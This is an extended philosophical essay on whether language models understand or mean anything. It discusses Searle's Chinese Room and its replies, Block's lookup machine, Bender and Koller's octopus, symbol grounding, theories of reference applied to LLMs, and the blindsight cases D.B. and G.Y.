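1. Programs are formal. A program specifies what to do with symbols by their shapes, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain, whichever language the believer would use to express it.
3. Form is not sufficient for content. Handling symbols according to their shapes does not by itself give them a meaning.

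It follows that running a program is never sufficient by itself for having a mind. Most critics attack the third premise, which the room is meant to support.

Searle's argument does not depend on determinism. If the rule book sometimes told the man to roll a die and pick one of two replies, he would still understand neither. Searle also did not think that physical causes rule out understanding, since he held that human beings are machines that can think. He allowed that people might build an artificial nervous system that thinks, perhaps with a different chemistry from ours. He accepted that a brain runs programs, in the sense that someone could describe it that way. He denied only that anything understands simply because it is running the right program.

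The argument applies to an LLM even though training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights. Computing the next token is arithmetic, which the man in the room could do on paper without knowing what the numbers were for. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, accepts the consequence that computing machinery, including neural networks, cannot understand anything.

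### The man and the rule book

Searle presented his example to several people who worked in artificial intelligence and named their replies after the places where he heard them. The systems reply came from Berkeley, his own university. According to this reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system he is part of does. That system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of characters.

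Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle inferred that the system wouldn't either, because it would be just a part of him.

That inference is weak. A woman's immune system is part of her, and it can tell one strain of a virus from another even though she can't. So part of a person may be able to do something the person can't. Searle would say that immune systems tell things apart only in a figurative sense, but he would still need a reason to think that every part of the man lacks whatever the man lacks.

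Suppose the programmers wrote the Chinese replies in the character of an old woman from Chengdu. When asked in English where he grew up, the man answers Denver, but when the question is in Chinese, the rules have him answer Chengdu. If anyone understands the Chinese conversation, it doesn't seem to be the man, so his honest report that he understands none of it doesn't settle whether anyone else does.

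Searle considered a version of this idea in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this description of the Chinese subsystem assumes Searle's own view, which his opponents dispute.

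Searle made a stronger argument when he asked what reason there is to credit the system with understanding. The only reason he could see was that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He added that the stomach also takes things in, processes them and puts things out, so someone could describe it as running a program. If input, output and a program are enough, he said, the stomach understands things too. A defender of the reply can say that a system needs inner representations of hamburgers, which stomachs lack. That is a sensible requirement, but someone then has to show that the room meets it. At this point neither side has shown whether the system understands.

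### Cameras, water pipes and other people

People at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and arms to hammer nails. Its symbols would then have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that this reply gives up strong AI as he had defined it, because it makes understanding depend on more than a program. He also thought the extra equipment wouldn't help. If he were inside the robot, some of the Chinese characters he received could come from the camera and some he sent out could work the motors, but he wouldn't know that. He would still be manipulating symbols without understanding them.

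The first point is right, and it is a successful objection to strong AI. The second has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. No cell in a person's visual cortex knows that its signals come from an eye, yet the person sees. If the right connections to hamburgers can give a symbol its meaning (the problem of symbol grounding), the man's ignorance of those connections is irrelevant.

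In the brain simulator reply, from Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the program copies every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle found this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, who had said that nobody needs to know how the brain works to understand the mind. He then replaced the man's papers with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the order of the signals but leaves out whatever it is about real neurons that produces understanding.

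Searle compared this to other simulations, such as a computer model of lactation, which produces no milk. But a computer that imitates a clerk's addition produces a real total, so the dispute depends on whether understanding is more like milk or a total. Searle thought it was like milk, a biological product of a particular organ. However, a chemist can test a liquid for milk without considering what the cow can do. Searle never identified the property of neurons that matters, and he offered no comparable test for it. He called it an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry could understand things, but he didn't explain how a scientist would find out.

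This difficulty gives some force to the other minds reply, which also came from Yale. We know that other people understand Chinese only from their behavior. If a computer behaves the same way, it seems arbitrary to say that they understand and the computer doesn't. Searle dismissed this reply in a paragraph. He said his question was what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, and he thought he had shown that it can't be just a computation and its output.

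Logically, he was right, since there can be good evidence for something that doesn't exist. But the reply does reveal a drawback of his view. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, and we knew nothing else about it, it would be rational, even irresistible, to suppose that it had a mind. He would drop this conclusion if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. That discovery is evidence against the robot having a mind only if the third premise is true, so anyone who doubts the premise has no reason to drop the conclusion.

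### The luminous room

Searle's argument relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that such intuitions are unreliable, using an invented critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell had proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a bar magnet around in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic waves are not sufficient for light.

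The critic's magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, as light does, but their frequency is too low and they are too weak for anyone to see. If he waves the magnet twice a second, each wave is about 150,000 kilometres long and the frequency is two cycles a second, compared with roughly 500 trillion for visible light. The Churchlands thought that Searle's room might seem to lack understanding for a similar reason, because a man shuffling paper works so much more slowly than a brain.

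The gap is at least as striking for a language model. A fairly small LLM has about ten billion weights, and computing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. A man who did one multiplication a second without stopping would need over 300 years to produce a single token. Watching him for a few minutes seems a poor basis for judging whether the whole process involves understanding.

Searle replied that the comparison fails because physics explains how oscillating charges produce light, whereas symbols have no such causal powers. He had already written in 1980 that a formal program's only causal power is to produce its next stage when the machine is running. He was right that running the same program faster does not make it a different program. But his answer does not rebut the Churchlands' claim, which was that people cannot tell whether a program understands by imagining a very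 slow version of it, not that speed creates understanding. The luminous room takes away much of the support that the Chinese Room was supposed to give his third premise, though it does not refute the premise. The Churchlands doubted that the rule-based programs of the time would ever amount to minds, and had more hope for machines organised like brains.

The philosopher William Lycan gave a similar example. He asked readers to imagine being the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's sensory cortex. They would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this had anything to do with an experience.

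### Can enough syntax produce meaning?

Rapaport disputes the third premise. Since 1988 he has argued that the right kind of symbol manipulation is sufficient for understanding a language. He restates the case in "Semantics as Syntax", published in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017).

Rapaport uses "syntax" more broadly than to mean grammar. It covers the properties of any set of marks and the relations among them, regardless of what the marks mean. Semantics is the study of how the marks in one set relate to the things in another, such as how "Paris" relates to a city. Semantics therefore requires a second set that syntax does not, which seems to prove Searle right.

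Rapaport argues that the second domain is also in the brain. A woman who understands the word "hamburger" connects it with what she knows of hamburgers, such as their look and smell. In her brain, the word sets off some nerve signals, and the look and smell set off others. The connection is therefore a relation among signals in one brain, which is syntax by Rapaport's definition. If that relation is enough for her to understand the word, a computer with the right relations among its own marks could understand it too.

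Searle would answer that the man in the room could also have marks for the smell of hamburgers, and they would just be more squiggles to him. Rapaport can reply that nerve signals are no more meaningful to a single neuron. He is probably right that much of understanding consists of inner relations, such as the connection between a burned hamburger and an angry customer. It is more doubtful that such relations also determine what the marks are about. As the matching tables for modular addition and multiplication showed, one pattern can fit more than one subject. A very rich pattern will fit fewer, but it may still fit more than one. The woman's signals also arose through contact with real hamburgers, which a description of the signals alone leaves out.

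### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The replies to Searle leave open whether good conversation proves intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used the example of a machine much simpler than Schank's to argue that it doesn't. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people.

Imagine a very well-funded team that writes down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party responds sensibly. They might base that party's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way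 until the hour is up.

The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the writers thought of the pun for that point in the conversation.

The list would be impossibly long. Suppose the machine has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and consider only exchanges of 50 words in all. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of strings is

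10,000⁵⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were a sensible exchange, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ to store, or about 10²⁰ for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say doesn't help enough, because if the judge types 25 of the 50 words, there are still 10,000²⁵, or 10¹⁰⁰, possibilities to prepare for. Block himself estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation.

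Block replied that the machine doesn't have to be buildable. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible answers to anything anyone says. If a machine with this capacity but no intelligence is even conceivable, the claim is false. Block defended a view he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

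One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers, as Samuel thought a machine's intentions did. Block disagreed, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would show intelligence of its own. He contrasted such a machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play on both boards is no evidence that he is any good at chess. Copying is not the only problem, though. Block said that his own machine would be just as stupid if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because all it does is search the list.

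Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this diagnosis and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Defending this view requires finding a flaw in the behaviour of a machine that, by Block's stipulation, answers sensibly whatever anyone types.

Stuart Shieber (2006) offers a more practical reply, arguing that a conversation can show whether a machine meets the extra conditions Block wanted to place on intelligence, provided that people accept statistical proof in place of logical proof. No machine that fits in the universe could store enough replies for a long conversation, so a machine that keeps giving good answers to unpredictable questions is almost certainly not looking them up. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a later paper whose title states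 his conclusion, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

Shieber and Block can both be right. Block showed that good conversation isn't intelligence by definition, and Shieber showed that it can still be strong evidence against one way of faking intelligence. But Shieber's argument also assumes that the inner process matters, since conversation is evidence only because it rules out a process that would fake intelligence.

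### Why language models are not lookup machines

People who call LLMs parrots sometimes seem to have in mind a machine like Block's, which philosophers call a Blockhead. LLMs do memorise some of their training text word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite research showing that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They conclude that LLMs are not literally Blockheads.

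A list of conversations would need 10¹⁰⁰ replies to cover 50-word exchanges alone. A model with a trillion weights could store only 10¹² replies, even if each weight could hold a whole reply. An LLM must therefore work out most of its replies from something more compact than such a list.

New text proves little on its own, since a program that shuffled the words of a newspaper would also produce sentences nobody had written. An LLM's new sentences matter because they usually answer the question. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who grants that LLMs do more than repeat their data but thinks they succeed only on cases close to their training examples. This sceptic can point to tasks that an LLM does well until someone changes the wording slightly. An LLM could fail in this way without being a lookup machine, just as a student who hasn't memorised the answers can still rely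 on superficial resemblances between problems.

### Which inner processes would count?

Block admitted he could not say much about what his machine lacked. He called it richness of processing, and suggested it might have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He did not think every intelligent being must process information as humans do. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he argued, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent just because their minds used different mechanisms from ours.

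Even complex processing may not amount to thinking. Block imagined a robot double of a person, with a computer in its head that holds a complete theory of her psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the computer works out that she would say "Heraclitus" and makes the robot say so. This takes a great deal of processing, but Block thought the robot might only be calculating what her thoughts would be, without having any of its own. He conceded that he had not fully argued for this.

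In a note, he compared the robot with Searle's room. He held that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent, even if a little man inside does the manipulating. He suggested that the problem with the robot is that its inner states do not cause one another the way a person's mental states do. The person's liking for Heraclitus helps to cause her answer, while in the robot a description of that liking helps to cause it.

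On this view, investigators would have to look inside an LLM to learn whether it understood the story about the hamburger. They might look for a state that represents the hamburger as burned, and check whether changing that state also changed the model's prediction about the tip. If they found one that did, Block would have a reason to credit the model with some understanding. Searle would not be persuaded, because he would say they had only found more formal structure. He later argued that whether a state is genuinely about something depends on its connection to consciousness.

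## The octopus: can a system trained on text alone mean anything by its words?

Searle assumed that somebody could write rules good enough to let a person who followed them pass for a Chinese speaker. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which has to get whatever it needs from text. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that text doesn't contain everything it needs. The paper, by two computational linguists, is best known for a story about an octopus.

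### Coconuts and a bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words tend to appear in similar contexts. But if someone showed it a coconut and a mango, it would not know which was the "coconut". One day the octopus feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

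Small talk goes well, since the replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't try the instructions because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. B used to write "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer, and A would notice the deception if she had time.

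Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, and did so even when developers trained them only on text. People have written a great deal about bears online, whereas the islanders presumably had not. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without understanding can only memorise. LLMs are too small to store a reply to everything people might ask, yet they answer new questions. The story was wrong about what text-trained systems would fail to do. Such a system might still mean nothing by its words, even when its advice would save A's life.

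### Pairs with one half missing

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They treat meaning as a relation, M, of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened, and that intent is not itself a piece of language. Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same in every context, which a listener combines with guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. The listener has to infer, for example, that a photographer who says "do a Napoleon" wants a hand inside the coat.

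Text supplies expressions without the communicative intents behind them. To show what is missing, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever showing it what a program does, and then asking it to run one. They call the test ridiculous and say that is their point. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

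This concession weakens their case more than they admit, because ordinary prose also records what leads to what. A story might describe a man dropping a glass on a stone floor and then looking for a broom. Text therefore contains plenty of information about the world beyond it. An argument about missing data does not settle whether that information can connect the word "glass" to an actual glass.

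It is also unclear what evidence would count against Bender and Koller's view. Some translation programs had learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as other translation programs, this would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who can always choose the second option is making a claim about what "meaning" is, and no level of performance could refute it.

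Bender and Koller also cite research showing that infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin speech sounds from a Mandarin speaker in the room, but not from Mandarin television. This fits their argument poorly, because television pairs words with pictures. The finding suggests that babies need company to learn a language, but it doesn't suggest that every learner does.

### The Chinese dictionary

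Bender and Koller trace the difficulty to an older problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings that depend on its users. He introduced the comparison with learning a language, in his case Chinese, from its dictionary alone. This is very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by relying on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language, and a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

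Not every word needs its own link to the world. Harnad wrote that a girl who can recognise horses and stripes can identify the first zebra she sees if she has learned that a zebra is a horse with stripes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many words a reader must already know before definitions can supply the rest. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", a reader who knows "not" and learns either "big" or "small" from experience can work out the other from its definition.

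Harnad proposed connecting the first words to things through two kinds of inner representation. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern an object produces on the senses, and it lets someone judge how alike two horses look. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things people might confuse them with, such as donkeys. The word "horse" names whatever has those features. He suggested that a neural network could learn to detect these features, and that symbols built from such names would be connected to things through them.

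Harnad was more optimistic than Searle. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad's concerns only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that Harnad thought his problem had a solution. An LLM is a neural network, but that doesn't exempt it from the problem, because Harnad wanted the network to learn from how horses look, and a model trained on text gets only what people have written about them.

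### Borrowed reference

People often talk about things they could not identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms. In the 1970s Putnam and Kripke developed theories on which a word refers to something because of the word's history. Somebody gives a thing a name, other people learn the name from her, and they pass it on. A later speaker can refer to the thing even if he knows almost nothing about it or is wrong about it. A boy who thinks that Aristotle was a Roman general has a false belief, but it is still about Aristotle.

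Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply these theories to LLMs. The training text is full of words at the end of such chains. If an LLM belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant way, its "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, even though neither it nor anyone alive has met him. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts. The octopus still couldn't build the catapult, so this kind of reference involves very little understanding. But it undermines the assumption that a speaker must be able to recognise coconuts to refer to them.

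The main difficulty is that Kripke's chain requires each speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the person she learned it from was using it for, and it is doubtful that an LLM intends anything. Without this requirement, a man who heard about Napoleon and gave the name to his pet aardvark would be referring to the emperor whenever he called the aardvark by name.

Millière and Buckner report two answers. Steffen Koch argues that an LLM's design serves the same purpose as the intention, because Kripke needed the condition to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and developers build LLMs to reproduce the patterns in earlier text. Jessica Pepp drops the condition. People sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and small children use names competently, so she thinks mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on. Koch's answer seems sufficient for names like "Napoleon", since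 training penalises a model for using them in ways that people don't. But most words aren't names, and many have more than one meaning.

### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base their case on words whose meaning varies from one use to another. In their example, Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners think she means the cricket bat, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, and conclude that her intention determines what "bat" meant. They argue that if an LLM produces the same sentence and has no intentions, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about. They find the same problem in "Malik is quite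 tall", which may be true if he is compared with other five-year-olds and false if he is compared with people in general.

They accept that a speaker can sometimes rely on someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the remark and repeats it without knowing which bat the speaker meant, her report means whatever the speaker meant. But a new sentence from an LLM has no single original speaker to rely on.

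They then extend the argument to words with only one meaning in English. Any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and in their view the speaker's intention is needed to determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

Even if all of this is right, "meaningless" is too strong a word for the bat example. A sentence with two possible meanings and nothing to decide between them is ambiguous. Usually, something does decide between them. In an LLM, the numbers that stand for "bat" change with the words around it, so they differ between a paragraph about caves and one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. An LLM could even make Sita's mistake, if it processed "bat" as the animal in a cricket report and went on to describe its wings. Hattiangadi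 and Schoubye would deny that such a state is an intention, because they think an LLM's training and processing cannot give it the necessary attitudes. But the state does at least part of what they said required an intention.

They also qualify their conclusion by accepting that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what an LLM writes, as a walker can learn from a footprint that somebody has been along the path.

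### Libraries and new names

A library book is meaningful although the library has no thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a similar view of LLMs, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, an LLM's words have derived meaning because a causal chain connects them to words people originally wrote. The same is true of much simpler programs, such as an n-gram model, which picks each word from those that followed the previous few words in its data. If it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because somebody once wrote it about him. Text with no such chain would be meaningless, like a sand dune that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence.

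Bibliotechnism has the advantage of not requiring an LLM to have intentions, but it has trouble explaining names that the LLM invents. An LLM can draw a picture out of keyboard characters, invent a name for part of it, and keep using the name for that part. No earlier writer used the name that way, so the LLM can't inherit its reference through a chain of earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They respond that if the most manageable way to explain a system's behaviour is to attribute beliefs and intentions to it, then it has them. An LLM could then intend its new name to refer to part of the picture. Pepp suggests something less demanding, a basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which might come from the way an LLM processes its input and its own output.

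Inventing a name may require less than either answer implies. Some video games generate thousands of planets and label each with a random string of letters. Each label refers to its planet, though nobody thinks the game intended it to. But a programmer arranged for the game to label planets, while nobody arranged for an LLM to name the left ear of a cat made of brackets. The comparison with a library therefore fails here, even if the model intends nothing.

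### Meaning from relations between concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid the question of reference. According to Millière and Buckner, they hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though neither has an object to point at, and a perpetual motion machine couldn't exist. People use their concepts when they write, so an LLM can learn from their text how those concepts are connected. The octopus treated coconuts and mangoes as more or less interchangeable because it had read too little. With more text, it could have learned that coconuts have hard shells and that a mango makes poor ammunition.

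Harnad could accept the examples. A perpetual motion machine is a machine that keeps moving without a supply of energy, and anyone who has seen machines move and stop can understand the phrase the way the girl understood "zebra". The examples show that some words can have meaning without a referent, but not that all words could at once.

One objection to conceptual roles is that they change too easily. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, a woman who learns that whales are mammals changes what she means by "whale", "sea", "milk" and every other connected word. No two people would mean the same thing by any word. The meanings of an LLM's words would change with every adjustment of its weights during training. A defender can say that only some connections matter, but must then explain which ones, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do this.

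A second objection, which also applies to Rapaport's view, is that connections between words don't seem to determine what would make a sentence true, because the same pattern of connections can fit more than one subject. In Block's own version of the theory, a concept's role extends beyond language to what people perceive and do, and a model trained on text neither perceives nor acts in any straightforward sense.

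Landgrebe and Smith think that such a model doesn't even have the middle. They argue that sentences are connected as they are because people intended them to be, and that only a trace of this intention survives in the arrangement of the written words. In their view, a model captures these traces, and calling this "inferential semantics" just renames syntax. They are right that a correlation between two words is not an inference. But a trace can be enough to recover much of the intention behind it, and we have to examine the trained network to find out whether training does this.

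### Meaning as use

Some philosophers look for meaning in what people do together. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him one. Wittgenstein called this exchange a language game, and knowing what "slab" means in it is being able to take part. His view, often summed up as "meaning is use", can seem to favour LLMs, which learn how people use words. Bender and Koller object that Wittgenstein meant use in dealings between people, not the distribution of words in a collection of text.

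Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people and LLMs do play a language game together, but that only the people are answerable to its rules. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of meaningful speech as a practice of giving and asking for reasons. When a surveyor tells a buyer that a roof is sound, she commits herself to that claim. The buyer can ask for her reasons, and she may have to pay if the roof leaks. When a chatbot writes the same sentence, the user decides whether it is correct and whether to rely on it, and any blame falls on a person or a company. Fenoglio holds that greater ability would not change this, because being answerable is a position in a practice, and no behaviour can prove that a system occupies it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

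He describes several other recent attempts to apply Wittgenstein to LLMs, which reach different conclusions. In one of them, O'Connor argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an LLM is a fellow player.

Fenoglio explains well who is responsible for what a chatbot writes, but it is less clear that he has explained meaning. When a two-year-old points at a cow and says "dog", her father corrects her. He decides what is correct, and nobody holds her responsible for misinforming anyone. But she means something by "dog", or she could not have made that mistake. Fenoglio could answer that her family treats her as someone who will eventually be answerable for what she says. That is true, but it concerns her future, and she already means something by the word.

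### What later training selects for

Mollo and Millière think an LLM can acquire inner states about the world without seeing any of it. Like Dretske, they hold that to be about a thing, a state must carry information about it and have acquired the function of doing so, as the trained rat's inner state did with the light.

Text-trained models have a causal link to the world, because the world affected the people who wrote the text. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to the moons of Jupiter. It is harder to establish that a model's inner states have the function of tracking facts. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so the best continuation of a flat-Earth pamphlet is another false sentence. According to Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière find this function in later training, when people rank a model's replies. If the people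 favour accurate replies, training will preserve inner states that help make them accurate, and those states then have the function of tracking facts.

A critic can object that people reward replies they believe or simply like, so the function of the states may be to track what a reader will accept. A confident falsehood that nobody notices would then not be a malfunction. The proposal is more convincing when something other than opinion determines the reward, as when a developer scores a model's code by running it.

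### Pictures and tools

Bender and Koller's argument was about systems trained only on form, and many leading systems no longer fit that description. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), also uses "LLM" for models that process images, computer code and commands to other software. A typical image-processing model turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers like those it uses for words, and it learns to relate pictures to words by training on captioned pictures. An agent, as van Duijn and colleagues define it, also acts, observes the effects and uses them to adjust what it does next.

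Bender and Koller defined the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error and corrects the line has access to both the program and what it does, so for programming languages it meets their demand by their own definition. They also allowed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of English from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that the data reflected what speakers intended. So their argument doesn't show that a model which can find the coconut in a photograph means nothing by "coconut".

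Adding sensors would not persuade Searle, just as the robot with a camera did not. In the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), he thinks cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". That answer is no stronger here than it was against the robot. Landgrebe and Smith also reject sensors as a solution, in reply to Anders Søgaard, who imagined a machine learning what words refer to with a radio and a camera. They object that he assumes the machine has a will to understand the world, which they think no machine could have.

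Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to mean something. Later training can give a text-only model internal states whose function is to track things in the world, such as coconuts. And a model could learn which captions go with which pixels without any of its states acquiring that function.

Harnad's own position is harder to apply. He thought that meaning had to be built up from the senses, and he warned against plugging a camera into a finished symbol system, because picking out what the symbols refer to is most of the problem. Some developers do roughly what he warned against, training a model on text first and adding a component for images afterwards. But neither of the tests he proposed depends on the order of construction. The first is whether the system meets the formal definition of a symbol system, which he thought neural networks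 alone did not. The second is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to.

No current model passes the second test completely. A model may recognise a coconut in a photograph, but it has only read about the smell of one. People have gaps too, and a man born without a sense of smell can still use the word "musty" and rely on others to identify what is musty. Models and people therefore differ in degree, and the difference shrinks as developers add cameras, microphones and robot arms. Harnad thought that passing both tests, with abilities on a human scale, was as close as anyone could hope to get to what he called subjective meaning, but he did not claim that a machine which passed them would necessarily have it.

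## Blindsight: is there knowledge without consciousness?

Harnad accepts that a machine could connect all its words to the right things and still lack subjective meaning. Sceptics who argue from consciousness say that such a machine would know nothing, however reliably it identified objects, because it would feel nothing. Their argument needs two premises, that knowledge requires consciousness and that machines are not conscious. Much of the evidence about the first premise comes from a few people with brain damage who respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

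### D.B. and G.Y.

Most visual signals reach the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Someone who loses V1 on the right side can no longer see anything to the left of the point she is looking at. A man whom researchers call D.B. lost this part of his vision in 1973, when surgeons removed malformed blood vessels from his brain. In *Looking back*, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz (2010) recalls that the man's eye surgeon noticed D.B. finding an outstretched hand more accurately than expected.

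Weiskrantz had worked with monkeys, which cannot say what they see but can learn to choose between alternatives. He and the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington tested D.B. in the same way. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, D.B. moved his eyes only roughly towards where he guessed a light had flashed, but he was much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. The results surprised both the experimenters and D.B. Weiskrantz called the ability blindsight, a word he made up when someone hurriedly asked him for a talk title.

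Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, tested D.B. again in his sixties. A faint striped patch appeared in one of two time intervals, and he pressed a button to indicate which one. Guessing would have been right half the time. On his blind side he was right in 87 per cent of 30 trials, and on his sighted side in only 50 per cent. But he reported some awareness of 80 per cent of the patches on his blind side, which he described as "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen". When the experimenters mixed trials on the two sides at random, he reported no awareness of any kind on the blind side and was still right there in 84 per cent of 50 trials.

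D.B. is not an ideal case, because metal clips in his brain have prevented researchers from mapping the damage accurately, and he seems to have recovered some sight. Researchers have tested another patient, G.Y., even more. He lost nearly all of V1 on the left side in a road accident when he was eight, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes an experiment in which G.Y. pressed one of two keys to say which way a spot had moved, and one of two others to say whether he had experienced anything at all. As the experimenters reduced the contrast, he reported awareness much less often but kept getting the direction right.

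The likely explanation is that some signals from the eyes bypass V1. Only a minority of patients with damage to V1 show blindsight, perhaps because the damage often spreads to areas that these signals would reach. Weiskrantz had removed V1 from a monkey named Helen, who seemed completely blind afterwards. His student Nicholas Humphrey played with her and gave her treats for trying to use her eyes. He recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that within a week she started touching a little light when it flashed. After seven years of this she could run around obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

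Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig got something closer to a report from other monkeys, which had lost V1 on one side. These monkeys were very good at locating lights on the blind side. In a second task, Cowey and Stoerig trained them to press a separate panel whenever no light appeared. The monkeys also consistently pressed this panel when a light appeared on the blind side.

### Faint vision and cautious answers

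The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that these patients do see something. He thinks this experience guides their answers, but is so faint and so unlike normal vision that they don't call it seeing.

His argument uses signal detection theory, which treats a decision about a faint stimulus as a judgement about a noisy signal. Suppose a woman's visual system produces a signal with an average strength of 0 when there is no light and 2 when there is one. The strength varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She is cautious and says she saw a light only when the signal is stronger than 4. She will then report about 2 per cent of the lights and seem almost blind.

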